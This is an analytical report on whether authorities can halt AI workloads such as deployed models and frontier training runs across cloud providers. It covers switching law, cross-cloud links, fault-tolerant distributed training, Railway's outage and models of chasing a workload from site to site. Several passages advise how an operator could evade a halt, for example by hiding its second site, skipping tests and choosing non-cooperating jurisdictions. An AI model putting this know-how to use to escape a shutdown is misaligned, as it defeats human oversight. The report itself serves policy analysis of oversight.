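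The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a provider may demand at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if it justifies why 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running throughout the move. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data. The law firm Mills & Reeve calculates that a switch can take as little as three months.

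From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching at all. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the ban covers fees for moving data out but not early termination penalties.

These rules would be of little help to a halted operator. Three months is a long time for a service to be down, and the Act's switching procedure is written for customers who ask to leave while their contract is still in force. AWS and Google offer free exit transfers, but customers must apply and be approved, according to TechRound, and a suspended customer may not get that approval.

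The Act matters more before a halt, when an operator is building its second site. Running two clouds side by side does not count as switching, so the ban on charges doesn't apply. Article 34, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, lets providers charge only what the transfer costs them. Google charges nothing for such transfers through its Data Transfer Essentials service, as Computer Weekly reported. The EU wrote these rules to increase competition, but by making second copies cheaper, they also make a halt easier to undo.

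### Private links between rival clouds

An operator that copies data between clouds all day may prefer to use a private link rather than the public internet. Until recently, it had to build that link from several companies' services, which could take weeks or months, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Azure Multicloud Interconnect for AWS*.

AWS announced a simpler link to Google Cloud in late 2025 and opened it to all customers in April 2026. Set-up takes minutes, according to AWS. The customer picks a region at each cloud and a bandwidth, gives AWS the ID of its Google project, and receives a key to enter on Google's side. Each link runs through at least two buildings, so a fire in one doesn't cut the connection. The service launched in five pairs of regions, including Frankfurt, London and northern Virginia. Oracle's version was in public preview by May, and Microsoft has since announced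 one that will offer up to 100 Gbit/s once generally available.

AWS charges by the hour for the link's capacity, however much data crosses it. webhosting.today's *AWS connected its network to Google Cloud with no egress fees* (2026) gives a first-tier price of $12.33 an hour for 10 Gbit/s. That is about $9,000 a month, before any charge from Google, for a link that can carry 3.3 PB in that time. Moving the same data at FAST LTA's internet rates would cost roughly $160,000 to $300,000. Since May 2026 AWS has also offered a free 500 Mbit/s link (AWS, 2026). It would move the 1 TB of weights in about four and a half hours, which is fast enough for a copy made in advance, but the 10 PB archive would take five years.

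These links don't help an operator resist once the halt has begun, because AWS can close its end. A provider usually doesn't know where else a customer's workload runs, but a customer with one of these links has told AWS which Google project is at the other end. AWS could pass that project's ID to Google, which would shorten the halt time (H). An operator that expects to resist a halt would do better to copy its data over the ordinary internet.

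### Finding accelerators

Keeping data at a second provider costs little more than the storage itself, but keeping accelerators idle there is expensive. Many operators will therefore not have enough accelerators at the second site when the halt comes.

A provider may have no accelerators free even when a customer has a quota of 200. If a customer reserves machines, the provider sets them aside and the customer pays for them whether or not it uses them. Customers without a reservation rent on demand from whatever is left.

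Slack went through most of these options in three years. By early 2024 it was reserving GPU machines at AWS because it often couldn't get them otherwise. It then moved to Bedrock, AWS's service for running other companies' models, and bought guaranteed throughput there, often on commitments of one to six months. Its engineers forecast their needs several weeks ahead to give AWS time to find the capacity. A company that AWS halts suddenly couldn't give Google that much notice. Slack later moved its less urgent work to on-demand capacity, which was cheaper for uneven traffic but came from a pool shared with other customers.

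Computing capacity was still short in 2026, even for wealthy buyers. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a six-year, $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda amid fierce competition for computing power. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $10 billion over six years to Volta, a provider about a week old, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Demand for its products had surprised Anthropic, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for suppliers. Buyers also don't get chips as soon as they sign a contract, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and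 permits.

Accelerator scarcity affects large workloads far more than small ones. Brokers such as SkyPilot can search many locations for eight accelerators and often find them. Twenty thousand accelerators in one building, connected by a fast internal network, are much harder to find because operators don't leave such clusters idle. Most training methods work poorly on smaller groups spread across thirty providers.

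A halt also frees the machines that the workload was using, but they belong to the provider that ordered the halt.

### Moving a model to different chips

The available accelerators may be the wrong kind. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's GPUs, which every large provider rents out. Google also designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and AWS has Trainium. A model that runs on Nvidia GPUs at AWS can usually run on the same GPUs at Google with modest changes, but a model that runs on Trainium has to switch to a different chip if it leaves AWS.

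The weights are numbers that any of these chips can use. The software that does the arithmetic is harder to move. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX let engineers describe a model once and compile it for different chips, but the fastest systems also use small hand-tuned programs, called kernels, for the steps that take the most computation. Kernels for Nvidia chips are mostly written in CUDA, which doesn't run on TPUs or Trainium, so engineers moving a model to those chips have to find or write replacements.

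They may also have to divide the model differently. Large models don't fit in the memory of one accelerator, so engineers split them across several, and the best split depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast the chips exchange data. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the ported model can give somewhat different answers, and the company has to check whether they are worse. A basic port of a common open model might take a day if somebody has already done most of the work. A team at a frontier lab could need much longer to get a new model running at a sensible cost, unless the lab built it for several kinds of chip from the start.

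Slack avoided this work by renting models that the clouds already host. Its engineers never had to load weights at Google or write a kernel. They still had to write software that standardizes each cloud's commands and error messages, choose backup models for every feature, and get approval from their security and legal teams. Renting models this way only works if a rival cloud offers the same model or one that is good enough. A company that trained its own translation model would have to accept a stock model's translations until its own was running again.

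### Three workloads compared

An ordinary web service, a deployed model and a frontier training run face these obstacles in different proportions. The table assumes a 2 TB database for the web service, 1 TB of weights for the deployed model and a 14 TB checkpoint for the training run. The checkpoint is for a model with a trillion parameters. In a common set-up, each parameter takes about 14 bytes, two for the weight and twelve for the training software's records.

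| | Web service | Model served to users | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to restart | Database, 2 TB | Weights, 1 TB | Checkpoint, 14 TB, and the training data |
| Copy time at 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 13 minutes | 3 hours for the checkpoint; up to months for the data |
| Lost if the copy lags | Recent orders and messages | Nothing, unless the model has changed | Computing since the last checkpoint |
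| Machines | Ordinary processors, easy to rent | From a few accelerators to many thousands | Tens of thousands of accelerators or more, closely connected |
| Main obstacle, with a current copy elsewhere | Untested code and missing permissions | Free accelerators of the right kind | A free cluster of sufficient size |

A company can restore a deployed model in stages because each copy answers requests independently. If the company finds a tenth of its former capacity, it can serve a tenth of its traffic, perhaps for its best-paying customers first. A training run with a tenth of its chips takes about ten times as long, so a run planned for three months would take about two and a half years.

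A training run serves no user requests, so its operator can leave it stopped for a month while negotiating for chips, then continue from the checkpoint, which is small enough to store almost anywhere. A halt that looks successful after a week may therefore only have delayed the run.

### How AI companies spread their computing

The largest AI companies have already done much of the preparation that an operator would need to move a halted workload. OpenAI once used only Microsoft's cloud, but in 2025 it also announced large agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. Anthropic uses AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and Morningstar's analyst calls this spread deliberate.

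Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before offering shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to an amended version, Anthropic is to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud capacity. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the three companies deliver it.

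Google accounts for 44% of the three companies' total, Amazon for 40% and Microsoft for 16%. This split is more even than the 80/20 that the CMA found to be typical of customers with two clouds. If Anthropic's working capacity were divided the same way, a halt by Google would leave it with 56%. The real figure could be quite different, because much of the capacity is still to come and Anthropic has other suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

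Anthropic also has capacity it could redirect. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. A lab in this position could lose nearly half its machines and still have more than enough to serve its customers if it paused research. It would need the weights at the surviving sites and versions of its models that run on the chips there. Anthropic already uses Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and it plans to add AMD GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

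A service with many suppliers can still fail if it loses one. For example, users might be unable to log in if the login system runs only at the halted provider. The contracts are good evidence that a large AI company would have other providers to move to, but weaker evidence that it could move without an interruption.

The Volta deal also shows how quickly the list of possible sites can change. If an authority had listed Anthropic's providers in July 2026, its list would have been missing one by early August.

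### Training across several owners' machines

Spreading a single training run over several providers is harder than spreading a service, because the accelerators in a conventional run must stay synchronized. Each group of accelerators processes its own batch of data, and after every step all the groups combine their results before any can continue. This requires a very fast network, and one failed group can stall the rest.

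A family of methods based on DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, reduces the need for contact. Each group, called a learner, holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The learners then compare how far they have moved. If *θ* is the model they all started from, *θₘ* is learner *m*'s version and there are *M* learners, the average change is

*Δ* = (1/*M*) × Σ(*θ* − *θₘ*).

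The training software uses *Δ* to update the shared model, and every learner continues from the updated model. If the learners exchange results every 30 steps instead of every step, they send about a thirtieth as much data.

The original method still required every learner to take part in each exchange, so losing one could hold up the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program, the syncer, collects updates in the background while the learners keep training. It waits for a minimum number of learners, which the team set at one in most tests, and allows a short grace period for others to report. A missing learner gets a weight of zero. When it comes back, it copies the current model from another learner and rejoins.

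The Google team tested the method by simulating failures. The harshest training test simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink after failures and grow again. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models were about equally good. In another test, the researchers added learners whenever spare chips became available, going from 4 to as many as 16, and cut training time by 38%. They also trained one model on two generations of TPU at once.

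A learner halted by its provider looks the same to the syncer as one with broken hardware. Suppose an operator runs eight equal learners, three of them at AWS. If AWS halts its three, the other five continue the run at five-eighths of its original speed, so the remaining work takes 60% longer. The operator doesn't need to move any weights, because every surviving learner has a full copy.

The experiments only partly support this. Google owned all the machines, most of the failures were short, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The system also depends on the syncer. If a provider halts the machines running the syncer, the learners can keep training separately, but nothing combines their work until the operator restarts the syncer elsewhere.

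Other groups have trained larger models over slow connections. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a method that can train a model with 107 billion parameters over a 1 Gbit/s network, a hundredth the speed of the new Azure link. A somewhat smaller model, trained on machines that belonged to many independent owners, is more relevant to a halt.

That model is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call its training run the largest of its kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join without permission and leave at any time. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates over ordinary internet connections, so their GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an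 earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model with up to 14 approved participants, the figure was about 82%.

Losing a participant barely affected the training of Covenant-72B. The organisers paid contributors in a way that kept slightly more of them active than each round needed, so a replacement was usually ready when one dropped out. When participation fell for longer, the team extended the training schedule. The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. By 2026, LLaMA-2-70B was well behind the frontier.

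A full round of Covenant-72B's training had 20 contributors, so it used at least 160 GPUs, while frontier runs use tens of thousands of accelerators or more. The methods might work at that scale, since Douillard and colleagues found that theirs did better relative to conventional training as models grew. A lab with contracts at five providers would also have far better networks than Covenant-72B's volunteers. For now, an authority can probably stop a frontier run by halting one or two very large clusters, at least until the operator finds others.

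Every contributor to Covenant-72B uploaded its updates to storage at one company, Cloudflare, which could therefore have interrupted the whole run without shutting down any GPUs. The software that chose which updates to use also ran on a single blockchain. A provider that halted one or even five contributors would have barely affected the run.

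## Shared dependencies that can stop every site at once

Like Covenant-72B's training run, ordinary services that run on several clouds often have a shared dependency, and their operators may not notice it until it fails. When Google suspended one customer's account in May 2026, applications that the customer ran at AWS and on its own machines also became unreachable.

### Railway's outage of 19–20 May 2026

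The customer was Railway, which hosts applications for about 3 million users. Railway finished moving to its own machines in March 2025, but early in 2026 it needed more capacity and began renting from AWS and Google again. Throughout, it kept its main database and its API, the interface through which programs send it commands, at Google. Railway's *GCP Suspension Outage* (2026), a set of answers for customers, explains that staff had considered this an acceptable risk and hadn't expected automated enforcement to remove the account. Railway was spending about $2 million a month at Google, according to The Stack.

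Requests to an application on Railway first reach an edge proxy, a server that passes each request to the right machine. The proxies keep a cache, or temporary local copy, of the routing table that lists those machines. They refreshed it from Railway's network control plane, which ran at Google. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
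| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures in the API |
| 22:20 | Google's automated systems suspend Railway's account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but the machines are still stopped and the disks unavailable |
| 22:35 | Cached routes begin to expire, and applications at AWS and on Railway's own machines return errors |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
| 01:30 | Machines at Google begin to recover |
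| 01:38 | The network is back, and the edge proxies serve traffic again |
| 02:47 | The code-hosting site GitHub starts limiting Railway's requests, which blocks some logins and all builds |
| 04:00 | The API, dashboard and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

Some of these times conflict. The suspension time, 22:20, is ten minutes after the first failures and one minute after the engineers identified the suspension as the cause. Google restored access after nine minutes if the suspension began at 22:20, or after about 19 minutes if it caused the first failures. Khanduri and De Arkland also write that the network kept operating for an hour before the cached routes expired, but their timeline gives 15 minutes. Perhaps the routes expired gradually and some lasted an hour.

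On either reading, the applications at AWS and in Railway's own buildings became unreachable after Google had lifted the suspension. Lifting it only gave the engineers access to the account again. Disks, machines and networking each had to recover separately, and nothing could refresh the routes until all three had recovered. The applications outside Google kept running all night, but no requests could reach them for about three hours.

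Google suspended many accounts at once without warning any of the customers. Railway calls the suspension a mistake. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ covered the outage.

One customer complained that all the copies of its application must have been at Google. Railway's staff checked the account and found copies at Google, at AWS and on Railway's own machines. The customer already had the multi-cloud deployment it was asking for, but the shared routing made it useless. InfoQ reported that customers who wanted to leave couldn't get their database backups either, because that required the dashboard or the API.

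A second shared dependency, GitHub, then delayed the recovery. The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so its systems sent GitHub a burst of requests, which GitHub restricted. Railway could not finish restoring its service until GitHub accepted its traffic again. Even after that, many customers had to redeploy their applications by hand.

### How a halt reaches other providers

A halt at one provider spreads to a workload's other sites if they need something the halted provider hosts. It usually spreads after a delay, because the other sites hold cached copies and unexpired credentials. If a site relies on *n* such dependencies, and *cᵢ* is how long it can work without dependency *i*, the site fails after

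*t* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*).

Suppose the translation company's AWS site gets its routes and login tokens from software at Google. If routes last 20 minutes and tokens last an hour, the AWS site loses its users 20 minutes after that software stops. If the company had its own routing, users would lose access gradually as their tokens expired. Because they logged in at different times, about half of the tokens would expire in the first 30 minutes and the rest by the end of the hour.

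Lifting a provider's halt before *t* may not protect the other sites, because the dependency may take hours to restart, as Railway's outage shows. The delay before the other sites are affected can also disappear. *Incident Report* (Chen, 2025) describes an earlier failure of the same network control plane, on 23 April 2025, when Google took the control plane's database offline for ten minutes of maintenance. Some copies of the control plane crashed, and each restart erased the routes they held in memory. They couldn't reload the routes until the database came back.

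Losing a dependency that engineers use only to make changes does much less harm to a running service. Railway's dashboard and deployment system failed for almost an hour and a half on 15 October 2025, but running services and networking stayed up (Over, 2025, *Incident Report*). When the API failed on 28 October, every running deployment again stayed online, according to Chen (2025, *Incident Report*). In May 2026, by contrast, the suspension also stopped the software that supplied the routes.

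A shared dependency can also disrupt sites worldwide within a single hyperscaler. In April 2023 the fire department ordered Google to cut power to one of three buildings in its Paris region for safety reasons. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023) records that a regional database then lost its quorum, the minimum number of copies that must agree before the database can accept changes. Some operations in Google Cloud's console and APIs failed worldwide. They recovered about four and a half hours later, when engineers removed Paris from the list of available regions.

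### Dependencies that commonly span clouds

The table lists eight components that sites at different providers often share. The delays are typical values and depend on how the operator has configured caches and credentials.

| Dependency | Who could withdraw it | Delay before the effect | How easily an operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control plane, which tells entry points where to send requests | The provider that hosts it | Minutes to an hour, as routes expire | With difficulty; spreading it over several providers can take months |
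| Domain name | The registrar, the registry that runs the ending (such as .com), or the company that runs the name servers | Minutes to about two days, as cached addresses expire | Name servers in hours or days; the name itself has no substitute |
| Content delivery network (CDN), which serves content from near the user and filters attacks | The CDN company | Seconds to minutes | In minutes with a second CDN in place; otherwise about a day |
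| Sign-in service | The identity company, or the provider that hosts the service | Immediate for new logins; hours or days for people already logged in | With difficulty if customers' accounts exist only there |
| Code host | The hosting company, or the cloud it runs on | None until the next deployment | Easily for the code, which engineers have on their laptops; less so for automated builds |
| Image registry | The provider or company that stores the images | None until a new machine needs an image | Easily with a second copy; otherwise engineers rebuild from source code |
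| Secrets store | The provider that runs it | At the next restart, or when short-lived credentials expire | Easily with a second copy; otherwise engineers request every password and key again |
| External model interface, through which a service uses another company's AI model | The AI company, or the cloud that resells the model | The next request | In minutes if the software can already use another model; otherwise days or weeks of testing |

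The components that stand between a service and its users can be hard to replace, as Railway found in February 2026 when attackers flooded its network and the product it used to filter their traffic failed. Railway turned to Fastly, a CDN company. Saraceno and Walton report in *Incident Report* that Fastly was protecting every customer about 18 hours later, including the time the two companies took to agree commercial terms. The rushed change caused certificate errors at about 2,700 active addresses. In May, with a CDN already in place, Railway dealt with slow traffic in one region by removing the supplier at fault. The disruption lasted 31 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated latency in US East edge network* (2026).

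Hours after the Fastly rollout, a fault at Cloudflare cut off the servers that translate Railway's domain names into network addresses. Cloudflare announced routes to those servers, and Railway announced a larger block of addresses containing them from its own network as a backup. When two announcements overlap, routers use the one for the smaller block. Some of Cloudflare's routers kept announcing the smaller block while its network discarded the traffic, so the backup route went unused. Services hosted on Railway were unreachable for several minutes, until a Railway engineer renewed the announcement through Cloudflare's dashboard. That fix would probably not have worked if Cloudflare had been halting Railway on purpose.

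A login failure does less harm to the service itself. When one hit Railway in February, all running services were fully operational, according to IsDown's *Some users might not be able to log in* (2026). A login failure matters more during a halt if the standby site uses the same login, as in the Azure runbook.

The code host, image registry and secrets store also matter mostly for redeployment. A GitHub outage on 8 November 2026 broke Railway builds that took their code from GitHub, but outages.live's *GitHub Outage Affecting Builds* (2026) reports that deployments started by hand or from the command line still worked. These tools have dependencies of their own. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted GitLab's image registry, build machines and web services for nearly three hours in June 2025. A company that ran everything at AWS but kept its images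 at GitLab could therefore have been unable to deploy during the Google Cloud outage.

A registry can also supply a bad image. After the May outage, many customers' databases would not start. In the same thread as Railway's answers, a customer called nightystorm traced the fault to database images republished that day with the usual version labels. Switching to an older image fixed it. Other customers simply redeployed, so this may not explain every case.

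An attack on Railway in October 2026 showed how much depends on stored secrets. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker stole a credential from the build system and used it to reach the image registry, internal source code and, eventually, the secrets in up to 1.85% of customer workspaces. Railway revoked the credential, twice stopped all builds, and later cancelled every user session and token. Builds were not available to all customers again until late on 22 October. On the evening of 21 October, about eleven hours after Railway had shut the attacker out, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) urged customers to replace every key and password they had stored with Railway. It also warned that they couldn't deploy new versions of their applications until builds resumed.

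The attacker was probably after keys to AI models, and Railway asked the AI companies to revoke all of them. A revoked key fails at the next request. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) explains that disabling a cloud service account, an identity that programs use to log in, can stop access immediately and interrupts every workload that relies on it. One such account may serve sites at several providers.

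### How dependable these halt points are

If an authority learned that software at Google set the translation company's routes, it could ask Google to switch that software off. The copies at AWS and in the company's own building would soon lose their users, and the authority would not need AWS's agreement or access to the building. This probably would not work a second time.

Railway began removing its dependency on Google within hours. Khanduri and De Arkland promise that the network will be able to find applications without the control plane at Google. Railway also planned to spread its database across AWS and its own machines, with Google's machines as a backup. With three equal copies and a majority needed to continue, the database would survive the loss of any one site, so an authority would have to halt two to stop it.

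When a halt works through a hidden dependency, its target learns to remove that dependency, and so can other operators who follow the news. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a Google customer lost its infrastructure. The publisher reissued the article after Railway's suspension, with a warning to Google's customers to have a plan B.

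Operators may take a long time to remove a shared dependency. After the failure of April 2025, Railway's Chen announced that regional control planes and a longer-lasting cache of routes were priorities for that spring. Thirteen months later, when Google suspended Railway's account, the network team was still working to distribute the routing table. The Stack reports that Railway had also fallen out with Google in 2023 over a reduced quota, but had stayed. Railway had tested whether its network control plane could survive the loss of several machines and components, but evidently not the loss of Google.

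New dependencies also appear, sometimes because of a repair. Fastly strengthened Railway's defences in February, and Railway's *[Retroactive] Elevated error rates on Edge Network* reports that requests in three regions later failed for a few minutes with a Fastly error. On 2 July 2026 Railway's engineers disconnected two faulty internet carriers from a site in the eastern United States. Railway connects each of its own data centres to at least three carriers so that the site can lose any one of them. Chen (2026), in *Incident Report*, explains that the third carrier at this older site did not supply a default route, the general path to the rest of the internet. The engineers hadn't known this, and the site lost stable internet access for about 20 minutes. A notice on the blog that carries Cooper's disclosure reports that new connections to domains across the platform failed for about five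 minutes on 30 September.

The October 2026 attack is only weak evidence that the May repairs worked. The API and dashboard were down for at least 13 hours, and Railway's *Dashboard and API unavailable, builds paused* (2026) doesn't list the edge network among the affected components, which would be consistent with a network that no longer needs the API. But running services also kept running during the API failure of October 2025, before the repairs.

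These examples show that a competent team can know about a shared dependency for a year without removing it, and can have others it doesn't know about. They can't establish how common such dependencies are, because most come from one fast-growing company that publishes unusually frank reports, and operators whose backups worked had no outage to write about.

An operator that expects a halt can look for shared dependencies by blocking all contact with one provider for longer than any cache or credential lasts. This drill would probably have exposed Railway's routing problem. It might have missed the Cloudflare fault, because the backup route would have worked if Cloudflare had become completely unreachable.

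An authority has more trouble finding the right component, because a secrets store or routing database inside a customer's account isn't visible from outside. Domain registrations, name servers and network addresses are easier to trace, since anyone can look up the companies responsible for them. Those companies may refuse to help with a halt. Acting through a shared platform can also stop far more than the authority intended. Suspending Railway to reach one customer, for example, would have cut off all the others.

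Domain names are probably the most durable of these halt points for a public service, because an operator that loses one has to tell every user where to go instead. They matter much less for a training run, because its operator only has to give the machines a new address for the syncer or the shared storage.

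## How much of a halt is undone, and how quickly

When no shared dependency carries a halt to the other sites, the halt lasts only until the operator gets the workload serving somewhere else. Its effect then depends on how long the operator takes to do that (the return time, R) and how long the authority takes to find the new site and have it stopped (the halt time, H). The simple model below uses invented figures to illustrate how the two interact. Estimates of R from tests, plans and surveys follow, and range from two minutes to several months.

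### The steps of a return

The return time is the sum of five steps:

*R* = noticing + deciding + building + loading data + redirecting users.

Suppose AWS suspends the translation company's account. The company has tested Terraform files for Google and a current copy of its data there, but no machines running. Its monitoring raises an alarm after 5 minutes, and its managers take 30 minutes to decide to move. Building the site takes 40 minutes, and loading the model weights onto the new machines takes 15. The engineers then change the address behind the company's domain name, and most users' devices take another 30 minutes to pick up the new one. These times add up to an R of 2 hours.

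If software like Slack's router detected the halt and decided how to respond, R would fall to about 85 minutes. Engineers can also start building while managers are still deciding, since leaving machines unused for an hour costs little.

Deciding can easily take longer than 30 minutes, because the managers don't know how long the suspension will last. If the provider says that the suspension is under review and may be over by the evening, the managers may wait for most of a day. If the copy at Google lags, somebody also has to merge two sets of records later.

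### Chasing a workload from site to site

Now suppose an authority halts the workload wherever it turns up. Each new site serves users for H before it goes down, and the workload is then off for R while the operator opens the next one. The share of the time it runs is

share = *H* / (*H* + *R*).

With H at 24 hours and R at 2 hours, the workload runs 92% of the time. If the authority cuts H to 1 hour, that share drops to 33%. The share depends only on the ratio of H to R, so halving H has the same effect as doubling R.

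If H and R vary from site to site, the formula still holds for their averages, but one site that stays hidden can account for most of the average H. For example, an authority might halt each of nine sites after an hour but take 15 days to find the tenth. If R is 2 hours, the workload then runs 95% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the operator never runs out of sites. If H is 24 hours, an operator with four more sites ready gets four more days of service and then stops, unless a provider reinstates an account. A small job that a broker can place at any of 20 clouds comes closer to meeting this assumption than a frontier training run does.

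Running time also overstates the value of a workload that restarts elsewhere after each halt. A translation service that works for only one hour in three would probably lose its customers long before the authority gave up. If a training run copies a checkpoint to another provider every 3 hours, it loses an average of 1.5 hours of work per halt, and the 92% falls to about 87%. If H were 1 hour, the run would make no progress, because the authority would stop each site before it could send out its first checkpoint.

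In the model, H begins when the new site starts to serve. An authority could act sooner if another provider told it that the halted customer had just rented machines. If the authority stops each site *h* hours after the previous halt, the workload runs for (*h* − *R*)/*h* of the time. With R at 2 hours, the workload runs a third of the time if the authority needs 3 hours per site, and never resumes if it needs 2 hours or less.

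### When every site is already running

If one site is halted, an operator that keeps all its sites active doesn't have to wait for a new one, but it loses the halted site's capacity. Suppose the translation company has 50% of its capacity at AWS, 30% at Google and 20% in its own building, and its software can send any request to any site. The effect of halting one site depends on how busy the machines were beforehand.

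| Site halted | Demand met if all sites were full | Demand met if all sites were 70% busy | Total capacity needed to lose this site and still meet all demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (50%) | 50% | 71% | 2 times demand |
| Google (30%) | 70% | 100% | 1.43 times demand |
| Own building (20%) | 80% | 100% | 1.25 times demand |

To survive the loss of a site with a share *s* of the capacity, a workload needs total capacity of 1/(1 − *s*) times normal demand. An even split reduces that total, and three equal sites need only 1.5 times normal demand to survive the loss of any one of them. With the 80/20 split that the CMA found among customers with two clouds, surviving the loss of the larger cloud would take five times normal demand, and hardly anyone would pay for that much capacity.

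A company without enough spare capacity has to enlarge the sites it has left. If all three were full when AWS halted its half, the other two would have to double their capacity. The Google site can do that in minutes if the company's quota allows it and Google has enough free machines, but the company's own building can't grow until more hardware arrives. Until then, the company can turn away free users or put off internal work.

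### Stopping every site together

A chase favours the operator because the authority deals with one site at a time. In a joint halt, several site owners stop their parts of the workload at the same time. A site is covered if its owner has agreed to take part or if an authority can compel the owner to do so.

Suppose an authority stops AWS at 9:00 and plans to stop Google at 15:00. With R at 2 hours, the operator can be serving users again by 11:00 from Oracle, which had no trace of the workload when the authority checked that morning. If the authority instead stops every existing site within a window shorter than R, no replacement started after the first stop can serve users before the last site goes down. After that, the operator can revive the workload only from an uncovered site.

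That result holds only if the operator had no warning, since a warning lets it start building early. It also requires covered providers to keep refusing the operator for as long as the halt lasts, even if the operator applies under another name. A provider that stops the known machines but sells new ones to the same customer the next day is in practice uncovered.

Covering every site is hard. Suppose the workload has five sites, and each is covered with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five are covered is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that exactly one is uncovered is 33%, and the chance that two or more are is 8%. If the sites are equal in size and one is uncovered, the workload keeps a fifth of its capacity and can grow again from that site. For a 90% chance of covering all five, each site would have to be covered with probability of about 0.98.

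In reality, the sites' chances of being covered are linked. If three of the five belong to one provider, that provider's decision settles all three, and the chance of full coverage rises to 0.9³, or 73%. If a single decision settled all five, such as a treaty that the owners' governments all sign or all reject, the chance would be 90%. Links can also lower the chance of full coverage. If no two sites are ever uncovered at the same time, the five 10% risks add up, and the chance falls to 50%.

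The operator's choice of sites matters more than any of this. The 59% figure holds only if the operator picked its sites without thinking about coverage. An operator that expects a halt needs only one uncovered site and can look for one, perhaps in a country whose government won't cooperate. Its chance of being fully covered could then be close to zero, even if nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity were covered.

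### A two-minute failover and an eight-hour plan

A test by GeekyAnts, a software company, shows how short R can be. *We Built a 114-Second AWS-to-Azure Failover. Here’s What We Learned* (2026) describes a warm standby at Azure whose machines were switched on but not running the application, and whose database continuously copied the one at AWS. The standby cost about 18% as much as the main site. Promoting the Azure database to accept changes took 12 seconds, starting the application took 33, and redirecting users took 60 to 90.

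The engineers' first drill took about 35 minutes and several manual fixes, the second about 8 minutes and one fix, and the third 114 seconds. In one failure, the application started before the promoted database was ready for connections. In another, Route 53, the AWS service that directed users to one cloud or the other, checked the health of the AWS site through the application's public address. Once users had moved to Azure, that address led to Azure, so the check passed and Route 53 sent everyone back to AWS, where nothing was running. The check then failed, Route 53 sent users to Azure again, and the cycle repeated. The engineers fixed this by having the health check use a separate address that always leads to AWS.

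The 114 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a failure and decide to switch sites, because the clock started with the failover script. The database was also small. After each drill, GeekyAnts copied all of it from AWS back to Azure in 12 seconds, and even a 10 Gbit/s link carries only 15 GB in that time. The most important limit for a halt is that Route 53, which redirects users to the other site, belongs to AWS. The design works when the AWS site breaks down, but a customer suspended by AWS might lose access to Route 53 as well as the site. Moving the domain to another company's name servers can take up to two days to reach every user, far longer than the failover itself. An operator that fears a suspension can avoid this delay cheaply by hosting its DNS with a third company from the start.

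The Azure runbook *How-to — cross-cloud disaster recovery* includes a timetable for its eight-hour target. After 15 minutes engineers apply the Terraform files, and after an hour they have machines and begin restoring the data. They deploy the applications from the second hour, expect the tests to pass by the fourth and redirect users at the sixth. They have the last two hours to reach full production load.

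The software and data are in place within a few hours, and checking takes up much of the remaining time. A company with cautious auditors will want those checks. An operator trying to evade a halt could skip most of the tests and perhaps reopen in half the time, with more risk of errors. It would also lose up to a day of data. The same runbook recommends a warm standby for any workload that must return in under two hours.

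### UniSuper's two weeks

In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud it ran for UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with about 615,000 members, and the fund had to restore its systems. UniSuper had set up copies in two regions to guard against losing one, but the deletion removed both, according to its joint statement with Google Cloud (UniSuper, 2024). iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that somebody had caused the deletion by leaving a field blank when setting up the system.

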